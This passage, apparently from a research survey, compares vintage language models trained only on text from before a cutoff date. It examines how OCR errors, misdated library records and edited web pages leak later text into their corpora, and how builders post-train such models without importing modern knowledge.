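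One experiment measured the effect of transcription errors by training models on several transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaging the results over 63 tests. With the same compute, models trained on conventional OCR output achieved only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning, using search patterns to find and fix common errors, raised this to about 70%.

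They don't give a formula for learning efficiency, but the most natural reading is that a model trained on raw OCR text learns as much as one trained on clean text with 30% of the compute. Builders would then need more than three times as much compute to match it using raw text, and about 1.4 times as much using cleaned OCR text. For a vintage model, the loss of text probably matters more than the loss of compute, because the number of books from 1890 is fixed, while builders can buy more compute.

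On this reading, scanning errors probably don't explain all of the remaining gap between talkie and its twin. The charts comparing vintage and modern models cover training runs from about 10¹⁷ to 10²² operations, and a factor of 1.4 is small compared with that range. If the charts show a wide gap on knowledge at equal compute, something besides scanning errors must contribute to it. But an average over 63 tests could hide large differences between them. Scanning errors may do more harm to names, dates and numbers, which a reader can't correct from the rest of the sentence, than to ordinary words.

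Scanning the books again with modern OCR systems built on language models would produce fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages. The team is therefore building its own OCR system for historical text.

### Different subjects

The mix of subjects in a corpus can change test scores a great deal even when the cutoff stays the same. Two of the economists' models, DatedGPT and PIT-1.5B, both have cutoffs at the end of 2024. DatedGPT was trained on the educational selection FineWeb-Edu. PIT-1.5B, the smaller model by Kelly and colleagues, has slightly more parameters and was trained on about 70% more text, all of it ordinary FineWeb. PIT-1.5B scored 64.3% on HellaSwag against DatedGPT's 53.2%, and its larger size and longer training may account for some of that lead. But on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, it scored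 30.4% against DatedGPT's 34.7%. Less educational text can explain this lower science score, which more training can't.

The larger PIT-4B, trained on a trillion tokens, still scored only 35.1% on ARC-Challenge. On that test, choosing the training text well helped about as much as using three times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

Talkie scored 35.6% on the same test and 55.8% on ARC-Easy, where PIT-4B scored 54.4%. The two models took similar amounts of compute to train. So on school science, a model trained on no text from after 1930 did about as well as one trained on web text up to 2024. Luo and colleagues tested talkie and Kelly and colleagues tested PIT-4B, so the procedures may differ a little, but this is unlikely to hide a large gap. When separate teams tested GPT-2 XL, their results differed by only about two points.

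The result is reversed on HellaSwag, where talkie scores 49.8% and PIT-4B scores 72.2%. HellaSwag's scenes come from video captions and online how-to articles, which cover everyday tasks, such as washing a dog, that books in a university library seldom explain. Much of school science, such as how levers work or why the seasons change, was already in the textbooks of the 1920s. The kinds of writing that people kept may matter more here than the cutoff date.

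### Tests in modern English

HellaSwag's modern English also puts a historical model at a disadvantage. To separate this from the effect of modern subjects, Luo and colleagues made two new versions of the test. For the first, they used keywords to remove questions that depended on knowledge or customs from after 1800. This left 5,362 of the 10,042 questions, on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. For the second, they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrite some of these in the prose of the 1800s, keeping the subject and trying to keep the difficulty. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewritten set has 2,048 questions.

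| Model | Original | Older subjects only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern subjects made little difference, unlike in the comparison between talkie and its twin. This makes sense because HellaSwag is mostly about everyday life rather than facts. The rewriting mattered much more. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained nearly four points, while GPT-2 XL lost seven and Qwen3-4B lost twelve. Talkie's small gain could be due to chance. Its training data may include enough prose from the 1920s for it to handle either style.

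Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 16 points on the original test and by less than two on the rewritten one. Scores moved in opposite directions, which shows that the style of the questions affects how the models compare, since a test that had simply become harder or easier would have moved all the scores the same way. These results don't establish that modern English accounted for the other 14 points, because the rewriting may also have made the questions harder in general or changed how easily a model can spot the false endings. The rewritten test is also unfair in the other direction, since Qwen3-4B has to read a style that is rare in its training data.

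*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with 983 million parameters, trained on 12,262 books that Liu selected as written before 1840. He tested whether it knew the courtesy names of historical people, the additional names that educated Chinese people took as adults. For each person, the model had to choose among four courtesy names. He compared it with Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about seven times larger.

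For people who died before 1800, the small vintage model chose correctly 82% of the time and the large modern one 73%. For people born in 1840 or later, the vintage model scored 35% and the modern one 66%. Courtesy names often relate in meaning to given names, so a model can beat the guessing rate of 25% without knowing the person, and the 35% may not reflect any such knowledge. On a general test of ancient Chinese with questions in modern Chinese, the vintage model scored 34%, while a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 38%.

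The courtesy-name results show that a vintage model can be more accurate about its own period than a much larger modern model. The collections used to train Lüshi-1840 had two advantages over most old English text. They had already been transcribed digitally, and they contain many biographies that give courtesy names in a set phrase. English models are less accurate about their own periods. In a test of dated events, described in a later section, the conversational version of talkie correctly recalled only about a third of the events before its cutoff.

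### Models with yearly cutoffs

The economists' models avoid most of these problems. Their training text was digital from the start, is in modern English, and covers the same subjects as the text used to train ordinary models. Any remaining gap should come from the cutoff or from a smaller budget.

ChronoGPT, the earliest of the three main series, performs about as well as GPT-2 XL. He et al. describe its performance on language tests as strong for a model under such a strict constraint. When Kelly et al. tested the 2024 version, it scored 43.9% on HellaSwag, about seven points below GPT-2 XL, which is nearly the same size. It scored about a point higher than GPT-2 XL on the two ARC tests.

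On average, DatedGPT compares better with models of its size, though its lead over SmolLM-1.7B, a small open model, depends on one test. In Yan and colleagues' evaluation, the 2024 version averaged 41.8% across seven tests, compared with 41.1% for SmolLM and 37.6% for GPT-2 XL. One test measures how exactly a model follows format instructions, such as a word limit. DatedGPT scored 35% on it and the other models scored between 15% and 18%, because several of them had not been trained to follow instructions. Without that test, the averages are 42.9% for DatedGPT, 45.4% for SmolLM and 41.4% for GPT-2 XL.

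PIT-4B is the strongest of the yearly models. Kelly and colleagues say researchers must sacrifice "very little" performance to avoid lookahead bias, but their results support this for only some tests.

| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT (2024) | 66.5% | 43.9% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 48.9% |
| PIT-1.5B (2024) | 76.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 30.4% | 53.8% |
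| PIT-4B (2024) | 78.9% | 72.2% | 54.4% | 35.1% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.8% | 62.0% | 72.2% | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 54.9% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 79.7% | 76.0% | 72.1% | 44.3% | 66.1% |

On PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects, PIT-4B scores only a point below Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size, but it scores 27 points lower on ARC-Easy. The two ARC tests and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, account for about four fifths of the total gap between these models. Even Gemma-3-1B, with a quarter of the parameters, has a slightly higher average than PIT-4B.

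Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap to scale, not the cutoff. They are surely right about the cutoff, because all the PIT scores in the table come from the final version, whose training text runs to the end of 2024, and Meta released LLaMA-7B in early 2023. But scale is at best part of the explanation. LLaMA-7B was trained on about a trillion tokens, as PIT-4B was, and Gemma-3-1B is much smaller than PIT-4B. The mix of training data may also matter, since Meta's included books, scientific papers and Wikipedia as well as web pages.

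Google also trained the Gemma models partly to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. The builder of a vintage model can't safely use a modern teacher, because its predictions reflect information about events after the cutoff. A larger vintage model could be the teacher, but someone would have to build it first.

These models lose little on the work economists built them to do. Yan and colleagues also ran their test on news headlines with PIT-4B, again using versions whose text ended the year before. A one-standard-deviation rise in its signal was associated with a next-day return 29.6 basis points higher, compared with 26.9 for Gemma-3-4B and 35.3 for Llama-2-7B. The Gemma and Llama training data may have included text about how the shares performed, so their results probably overstate their skill at interpreting headlines.

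### A cutoff at 2020

DatedGPT provides the cleanest evidence on a 2020 cutoff because its yearly models were trained in separate runs of equal length and differ mainly in the age of their training text. The table gives the base models' scores with five solved examples in the prompt. The 2019 model corresponds to a cutoff at the start of 2020.

| Text up to the end of | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of these four |
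|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67.2% | 34.6% | 48.8% | 69.8% | 55.1% |
| 2017 | 69.3% | 39.3% | 51.3% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| 2019 | 67.7% | 35.0% | 51.6% | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| 2020 | 68.5% | 37.8% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| 2024 | 71.6% | 40.2% | 54.6% | 71.3% | 59.4% |

Models trained on text up to the end of 2019 scored about three points lower on average than those trained up to the end of 2024. Some of that difference is noise, since Yan and colleagues trained only one model for each year and the 2017 model did better than the 2019 one. But HellaSwag scores improved fairly steadily across all twelve years. Leaked test questions can't explain the early gains, because HellaSwag wasn't published until 2019 and the score had already risen by three points between the 2013 and 2018 models. More likely, web pages gradually came to resemble the test more closely, or later collections contained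 better text.

These models are all small, and no one appears to have published the same comparison with larger ones. The DatedGPT models are too weak to show whether they lack advanced knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, models from every year scored around 25%, the same as guessing.

PIT-4B is three times larger, but its yearly versions don't isolate the effect of the cutoff date. They come from a single run, so the 2019 version had read much less text than the 2024 one. Kelly and colleagues also lowered the learning rate only over the second half of the run, which left the early versions unfinished. A lower score for the 2019 version could come from its earlier cutoff, its shorter training or its unfinished state.

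Some large models have an unintended cutoff near 2020. GPT-3, for example, was trained on web pages collected up to 2019. It scored about 79% on HellaSwag, well above any of the yearly models, so text from before 2020 can produce a much more capable model than PIT-4B. But the score doesn't show how much capability is lost to the cutoff, because there is no otherwise identical version of GPT-3 trained on newer text. OpenAI also used the training methods of 2020, and today's methods would produce a better model from the same text.

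Measuring the loss properly would require two large models with the same design, amount of text and post-training, one of them pretrained only on text from before 2020. The three-point loss at 1.3 billion parameters may not predict the loss in larger models well. Larger models learn more rare facts, so missing five years of text could hurt them more. Recent web text also contains far more worked solutions and explanations written by AI systems, which a 2020 cutoff is partly meant to exclude, and larger models may gain more from these.

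### Skills that research needs

Two models with similar scores on tests of school science and everyday scenes may not be similarly useful to a scientist, because those tests are far from research. With a cutoff at the end of 1930, the most serious loss is programming, because there were no computer programs to learn from. Given examples in its prompt, talkie can write only trivial programs. A model that can't program also can't analyse a large dataset, run a simulation or check its calculations by computer, which is how current AI systems do much of their scientific work.

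A model trained only on text from before 1931 would also not learn about Turing's theory of computation (1936), information theory (1948), the structure of DNA (1953) or nearly all research on neural networks. Alignment research draws on most of this work, but not the biology.

Older mathematics is better covered. The corpus should contain calculus, linear algebra and probability, along with Ronald Fisher's 1925 handbook of statistical methods. Talkie also did about as well as its twin on numeracy, although tests for models of this size involve simple calculations rather than proofs. Conventional OCR handles equations much worse than prose, so talkie may have learned less mathematics than one would expect from its corpus.

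A model with a 2020 cutoff would keep nearly all of these skills. Programmers had already published a great deal of code by then, and most of the scientific literature that researchers use was available. The model would lack the results of the COVID-19 vaccine trials, the protein structures that AlphaFold 2 predicted, and most research on large language models. Builders can also give such a model more science than web pages alone contain, because papers and patents carry dates. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a series of 149-million-parameter encoders, each trained on papers, patents and web text from up to a given year.

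## How does later text get into a historical corpus, and can it be kept out?

A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates on the documents in the corpus. Builders can't read hundreds of thousands of volumes, so they rely mostly on catalogue records to decide what to keep. Later text gets in when a record is wrong, or when the record is right about the work but someone has since added text to the copy.

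### From the shelf to the corpus

A book first published in 1925 might gain a new preface in a 1960 edition, as The Decoder points out. If a library catalogues its 1960 copy under the year of the first edition, the whole volume passes the date filter for a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, including the preface, any new footnotes and the publisher's advertisements for other books of 1960. Even a short preface matters, because editors often use prefaces to explain what happened after the author wrote.

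Translations cause a similar problem. About 1% of the documents in Kocur's Polish corpus come from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature that files each translation under the literary period of the original work. After training his models, Kocur read the library's record for each document and found 79 translations recent enough to be in copyright, plus 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. These 90 documents make up 0.04% of the corpus. Adding every other text whose translator or author lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, which is an upper limit because many of those people wrote or translated the texts before then. A modern translation of an old novel teaches a model later words and spellings, though it contains no news of later events.

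Copies of books also pick up marks after publication. Luo and colleagues found ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library" in their scanned text, along with mottoes, catalogue numbers and donor notes. The scanning company then adds its own notice, and TimeCapsuleLLM, whose corpus stops at 1875, outputs "Digitized by Google". The notice contains very little information about the twentieth century, but a model trained on many copies of it could learn that its books were scanned long after they were published.

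Software then converts the page images into text. Conventional OCR programs make errors that are mostly easy to spot. Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, read old pages far more accurately, but their errors tend to be plausible and are shaped largely by the modern text they were trained on. Levine and colleagues found that these models inserted modern facts into transcriptions of old pages, but they don't give a count.

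In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko measured a similar tendency in spelling by giving 11 such models pages from Russian books of 1750–1800. The best one got 3.4% of characters wrong, while three conventional OCR programs got 22% to 46% wrong. But the models repeatedly replaced letters that Russia abolished in 1918 with their modern equivalents. One letter, ї, was already going out of use when these books appeared, and even the most faithful model kept only 30% of its occurrences. Some models also inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great had removed from secular printing decades earlier. Stating the book's date in the prompt did not solve the problem.

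Levchenko attributes the modern spellings to the models' training text, which rarely contained the old spelling because editors have reprinted most earlier Russian literature in the new one. A vintage model trained on those reprints would also learn the modern spelling, even from nineteenth-century novels.

### How often catalogue dates are wrong

*An Assessment of Google Books' Metadata* (James and Weiss, 2012) checked the author, title, publisher and year in 400 randomly chosen Google Books records and found errors in 36% of them. Wrong years account for only part of that figure.

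In 2009, the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg complained about the publication dates in Google Books. His blog post *Google Books* lists works that Google dated to 1899, including Stephen King's *Christine* and a biography of Bob Dylan. In The Chronicle Review's *Google's Book Search*, he describes a search for books from before 1920 that mention a "candy bar", in which 46 of the 66 results had the wrong date. He didn't think this 70% error rate was typical of the whole collection, since a search for a modern phrase picks out the modern books. The same effect makes wrong dates dangerous for a vintage model, because even if very few records are wrong, the misdated books supply most of the passages about later events.

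Some dating errors come from miscopying a digit. O'Toole (2022), in *Google Books dating error category*, describes years in which a zero has replaced a nine, so that 1893 becomes 1803. The same mistake would turn 1993 into 1903 and let a modern book past a 1930 cutoff. Nunberg found that many other errors arose when Google's software tried to extract the year from the scanned pages.

Errors in a record can persist because HathiTrust generally leaves them for the library that supplied the record to correct. It makes an exception in urgent cases where a wrong record has exposed an in-copyright book to the public. The exception helps builders of vintage models, because the most harmful error for them is a modern book with an old date, but someone has to notice the error first.

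Mistaking an old book for a new one only loses the builder some text. But if one volume in a thousand in Harvard's collection were a modern book with an old date, the collection would include about 980 such books, or 240 million tokens. A rate like this is realistic. Before cleaning, the name Hitler appeared in 331 of the 298,102 documents in Kocur's collection, or about one in 900, though some of these may have been old texts with a modern introduction.

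### Journals and series filed under their first year

The main date in a library's catalogue record is the year of printing for a single book, but for a journal or series it can be the year the publication began. A library usually has one record for a whole journal, so if a scanning project attaches that record to every volume, a volume from 1964 carries the same date as one from 1789. Luo and colleagues discovered this flaw in their own filter, which used the main date in the records for Harvard's books.

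The researchers found the flaw by tracing TypewriterLM's answers about events after its 1913 cutoff. When asked in which year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model replied that the proclamation came on 27 November 1918. They found a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, but call it only a "potential source". The passage dates the declaration to 18 October, and the date in history books is 28 October. The model's answer has the right year but matches neither date, so it may have combined several sources or made up the day.

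When a question described the Civil Rights Act without giving its year, an earlier version of the model answered 1964. The likely source is the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has been published since 1789. The matching passage also mentions fair housing legislation, which Congress passed in 1968, so the volume is at least 55 years too late for the corpus. The current version of the model doesn't give exactly the same answer.

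Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source of a third leak. One conversational version of TypewriterLM gives 1919 as the founding year of the International Labour Organization and mentions a conference in Washington, where the organisation held its first conference that year. The knowledge may come from another late volume, or it may have entered during post-training, which the next section covers.

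Harvard included only out-of-copyright volumes, which should keep out most journals from after 1930, whatever date the catalogue gives. But this restriction can't keep out the House journal, which has no copyright because it is a government publication, or most volumes from 1914 to 1930.

The problem could affect a large part of any research library. HathiTrust's 17.6 million volumes cover 8.5 million book titles and about 470,000 serial titles. If each book title were one volume, serials would make up the other 9.2 million, but the true number is lower because many books run to several volumes. Word historians, who search old texts for the first use of a phrase, knew about the problem before Luo and colleagues ran into it. O'Toole mentions in a message that a colleague had already described it in Google Books.

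Dating each volume or issue of a serial separately would be better than discarding every serial, which would remove scientific journals and most newspapers. In Kocur's corpus, periodical issues make up 94% of the scanned documents, and each issue has its own record. Among documents whose file identifier contains a year, that year matched the catalogue in 98.6% of cases. Luo and colleagues plan a finer filter for future versions.

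### Searching the text for signs of a later date

Since records can be wrong, builders also examine the text itself. Luo and colleagues delete known artefacts, such as library stamps, web addresses, publishers' addresses and the credits of modern editors, and keep the rest of the document. These rules work only on text with a recognisable form, so they would miss a preface from 1960 written in ordinary prose.

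For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for anachronisms using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Runs of words are useful because many later names combine older words. "United" and "nations", for example, were both common words in 1900. Phrases can still mislead, since "new deal" was already an expression from card games, and "President Roosevelt" in a book from 1905 means Theodore Roosevelt, not Franklin.

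In *Toward Enhanced Metadata Quality of Large-Scale Digital Libraries*, Guo, Edelblute and colleagues found that pairs and triples of words worked better than single words for estimating when a HathiTrust volume was published. They also used scanning errors as a clue, presumably because older typefaces produce different errors. Someone building a historical corpus could use such estimates to find books whose catalogue dates look wrong.

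Talkie's classifier let a good deal through. When asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws from the New Deal, his programme of economic reform. It dated two of them to 1935, though all three date from 1933. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters in one place and to the current 13-billion-parameter version in another. They also report that the current version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet this is the model that said in The Decoder's article that no second world war was coming. One ignorant answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has never read about an event. (A later section describes more systematic tests.)

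One weakness of the classifier is that it accepts or rejects whole documents. A book of 100,000 words with a two-page modern preface contains very few anachronisms for its length. A lenient classifier therefore keeps the preface, and one strict enough to catch it discards the whole book. Scoring each page separately would avoid this choice, but a single page gives the classifier much less evidence.

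Kocur describes his filter in much more detail. He began with words that looked modern and checked how people had used them before 1919. Many were useless as evidence. "Telephone" appeared in 72,719 documents, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators in 1905–07 had already used the name that communist Poland later took. For weaker evidence, such as the word "internet" or a date after 1918, he also required modern spelling. Polish spelling rules issued in 1918 made *-cja* the only standard ending for words that many printers had spelled with *-cya*, so a high share of *-cja* suggests a later text. English had no such reform, so this clue isn't available for English corpora.

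| What the check looked for | Documents excluded |
|---|---|
| Names and words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo" | 450 |
| Modern publishers' text, such as copyright lines and ISBNs | 900 |
| Weaker signs, such as "computer" or a web address, with modern spelling | 1,532 |
| Two or more dates after 1918, with modern spelling | 525 |
| Later works and translations in Wolne Lektury's catalogue | 277 |
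| Scans from the Internet Archive's collection of modern books for loan | 13 |
| Near-identical copies | 418 |
| Documents excluded by hand | 33 |

Some documents failed more than one check, so the rows overlap. In total, 3,733 documents failed at least one, making up about 2.5% of the text. The third row may include genuinely old documents, because libraries print web addresses on their scans and some periodicals used the modern spelling well before 1918.

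Dates mentioned in a document were an unreliable sign of when it was written. In one encyclopedia, OCR had turned 1289 into 1989. Old texts also mention future years, as in a report of a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a comic story from 1905 set in 1953. Kocur kept 249 documents that had three or more late dates but old spelling, because he judged that most of the dates were misreadings. His check also had less evidence to work with because an earlier cleaning step had deleted tables and other lines with few letters, which contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029.

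A builder needs more than one kind of check to keep later text out. The catalogue's date field flagged none of the 13 scans of modern books. Kocur found them by looking up each file's source collection. After settling his rules, he read samples of the documents they were most likely to misjudge and found one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. It contained two late dates but not quite enough modern spelling for the filter to exclude it. He warns that later text can still pass if it avoids modern words and dates.

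Training OCR software on period text helps keep out modern facts and spellings introduced during transcription. Levchenko trained an existing OCR model further on 575 hand-corrected pages of eighteenth-century Russian. It got 1.8% of characters wrong on new pages, about half the error rate of the best vision-language model, though the two figures may not come from the same pages. Preparing the training pages takes a lot of work, and a builder would have to repeat it for other languages and styles of print. Even a perfect version of the system that Levine and colleagues are building would still transcribe later text printed in the book, such as a preface from 1960.

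### Web pages that change after their date

For cutoffs near the present, builders use web pages, which their owners can edit without changing the date at the top. An article dated March 2021 may include an update from 2023, and the page around it may now link to this week's headlines.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often later information gets past search-engine date filters, using 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. For each question, the researchers limited Google results to pages from before a certain date. For 71% of the questions, at least one retrieved page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. The rates were higher for DuckDuckGo on a similar set of questions, at 81% and 55%. The causes included page updates, links to related stories, unreliable dates,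 and clues from what pages left out. Pages with older dates leaked more often, probably because they had had more time to change.

The researchers then tested how much this helps a forecaster. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it. The study concerned search results, not training text, but someone who built a corpus by downloading pages today and sorting them by their stated dates would have the same problem.

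Dating each page by when Common Crawl copied it keeps later text out of the yearly models' training data. But the text may be years older than the copy, so a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff suggests.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and tested how well language models predicted the text of each version. They called the month whose versions a model predicted best its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Pythia's training text included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected. RedPajama's training text included a copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

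To find out why, they searched RedPajama's training text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls that had collected old copies of Wikipedia pages. The software used to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The builders of the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but the data still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Blocking a modern source's website could fail to keep its text out of a historical corpus for the same reason.

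In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a different method on newer models. They asked 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which a model's answers suddenly got worse. The first three rows of the table come from Cheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Pęzik and colleagues.

| Model | Stated end of the text | Measured cutoff |
|---|---|---|
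| Pythia | March 2020 (Wikipedia) | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 (Wikipedia) | mid-2019 |
| Falcon, web text only | February 2023 | about January 2020 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, then May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, then December 2024 |

Where a model has two dates, its answers got worse in two steps, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may correspond to separate stages of training. Sources within one corpus can also end at different times. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that documents from the committee that sets American interest rates stop in November 2022.

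In nearly all of these differences, the measured cutoff is earlier than the stated one, which is the safe direction for a vintage model. But a measured cutoff shows only where most of a model's knowledge ends, so an early one doesn't rule out leakage from a small amount of later text. RedPajama's text matched 2019 best even though it contained a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. The early measured cutoffs do suggest that a yearly model with a stated cutoff of 2019 mostly reflects the web of several years before.

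### What later generations chose to keep

Even if every document in a corpus were from before the cutoff and contained no later text, the corpus would still depend on later decisions. Librarians decided which books to keep, and scanning projects decided which of those to copy. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans calls this a "shadow of the future" on past data.

These choices can be concentrated in a single library. The Jagiellonian in Kraków scanned 79% of the text in Kocur's corpus, so any region or type of writing it neglected is scarce in the corpus. Of the scanned documents, 62% come from Austria-Hungary, which ruled Kraków, and only 23% from the Russian Empire, which ruled Warsaw. A model trained on this text will reflect the Polish press of Kraków and Lwów more than that of Warsaw, an imbalance that no single document would reveal.

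Later fame has a similar effect. A corpus with an 1899 cutoff can fairly include Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas, which had little influence until 1900. But a builder who adds a selection of important scientific papers will probably choose Mendel's, and so give it far more weight than it had for readers in 1890. If the model then seems to anticipate genetics, that is partly because the builder chose the papers with hindsight.

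Web text has the same problem over a shorter period. The DatedGPT models were trained on pages from FineWeb-Edu, whose builders had Llama 3, a Meta model from 2024, grade a sample of pages for educational value. They then trained a classifier on those grades and used it to choose pages from every year. Llama 3 therefore influenced which pages the 2013 DatedGPT model was trained on, even though all of them date from 2013 or earlier.

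No filter can remove the effect of later people choosing which texts to keep and copy, because filters look for text written after the cutoff, and all of these documents were written before it. A builder could give more weight to neglected kinds of writing, using old publishers' lists as a guide to what people printed at the time, but that can't bring back books that no library kept. Still, a model can learn much less about the future from this selection than from an ordinary leak of later text. For example, Ada Lovelace's notes on the Analytical Engine are far better known today than they were in 1843, so a corpus built now may well contain a disproportionate number of copies. A model might learn from this that computing machines mattered to someone, but not how anyone later built one.

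## Can such a model be taught to answer questions without modern help?

A base model is awkward to question because the user has to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. Luo and colleagues asked the base and conversational versions of talkie about events from before its cutoff, and the conversational version gave a fully correct answer about twelve times as often. Liu, whose Lüshi-1840 is only a base model, points out that such a model can't report its own cutoff.

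Developers of ordinary models can download hundreds of thousands of post-training examples, but people and AI systems of the 2020s wrote them. Levine and colleagues rejected such examples for talkie because they would bring in modern knowledge, modern style and "expectations of what a chat assistant ought to be like". An example about planning a holiday might mention airlines, and one about cooking might use bullet points. Even an example with neither would teach the model to act as a polite, tireless assistant who will help anyone with anything, a role whose closest equivalents in a 1913 library are an encyclopedia and the letters page of a magazine.

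Luo and colleagues argue that deleting the examples that mention modern things, or asking a modern model to write in an old style, would still leave the choice and frequency of words modern.

### Modern answers, with or without a filter

The builder of GPT-1900 used the easiest method, training it on answers that modern models had written freely. Willison notes that Mr. Chatterbox, the small Victorian model, also depended on conversations written by modern models.

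One version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, was trained on 32,489 conversation pairs chosen to exclude strong opinions, political positions and moral judgments that did not suit the period. It is the starting point for models meant to reason about physics, where such opinions would be a hindrance. But most people in 1900 had a view on tariffs or votes for women, and this version was trained on fewer examples of such views. Filtering of this kind can therefore change a model's apparent values even though it adds no modern facts.

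The ChronoGPT models learned from existing examples screened for later knowledge. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) removed computer code and non-English text from three public collections. They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether each remaining example mentioned anything that appeared, or only became important, after 1999. They kept an example only if GPT-4.1 found no such reference and gave that finding the highest confidence score. That left about 425,000 examples, about 67,000 of them from GPT-3.

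He and colleagues used this one set for every model, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. In tests after this training, none of the models correctly named a president or completed a sentence about a major event from after its cutoff. When the researchers used the models to trade on news headlines, the model from the year before each headline beat the average of the others, but by less than in their earlier work with the base models. They suspect that training all the models on examples from a single period made each one match the language of its own years less closely.

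They describe that period as the years before 2000, which is true only of the facts in the examples. The check covered later knowledge but not style, so the examples could still read like chatbot conversations from the 2020s.

### Old reference books and a modern judge

Levine and colleagues trained talkie to converse in three stages. They began with old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias and collections of fables. A dictionary entry for "barouche" can become a request to define the word, followed by the printed definition, and a specimen letter declining an invitation can become the reply to a request for one.

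Next, they generated artificial prompts for tasks such as summarising a document, answering a direct question or keeping up a conversation. Talkie wrote replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, judged them. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which makes the reply the judge prefers more probable relative to the one it rejects. For a prompt x with preferred reply a and rejected reply b, the standard version minimises

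−log σ(β[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))]).

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. In this formula, the judge's choice determines only which reply is a and which is b.

During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. The starting score suggests how well the old reference books alone had taught the model to follow instructions. Part of the rise may reflect talkie learning Claude's preferences, because Claude both guided the training and gave the ratings.

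In the last stage, talkie's developers generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, kept the better ones, and trained talkie on them to smooth out remaining faults.

Claude's influence was easy to see in an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters. After the second stage, it was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of popular web articles, though nobody had given it a modern list to copy. If a judge rates lists even slightly higher than paragraphs, thousands of comparisons will push a model towards them.

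A judge that only compares replies can't insert a fact that the model would never produce, but it could strengthen facts that have already leaked in. If talkie names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 in one reply and somebody else in another, a judge trained on modern text may rate the correct reply higher, and training would then make the leaked fact easier to bring out. Training would reinforce lucky guesses in the same way, which is a problem for anyone testing how well a vintage model forecasts.

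### Answers made from the source's own words

Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of influence by restricting the vocabulary of the answers in their training examples. They started from a passage p in a document from before 1913 and accepted an answer y only if

W(y) ⊆ V(p) ∪ A,

where W(y) is the set of words in the answer, V(p) is the set of words in the passage, and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program checks every answer and discards those that break the rule. It makes small allowances for scanning errors and grammatical endings, so that it can match a word that the page splits with a hyphen, for example. They call the method lexically grounded instruction tuning.

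The rule keeps out modern words, but it doesn't ensure that an answer is true. If a passage says that Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, the rule rejects "Prussia won the war" because "won" and "war" are not in the passage, but accepts the false answer "Austria defeated Prussia in 1866". The rule also becomes less strict with longer passages, which supply more words.

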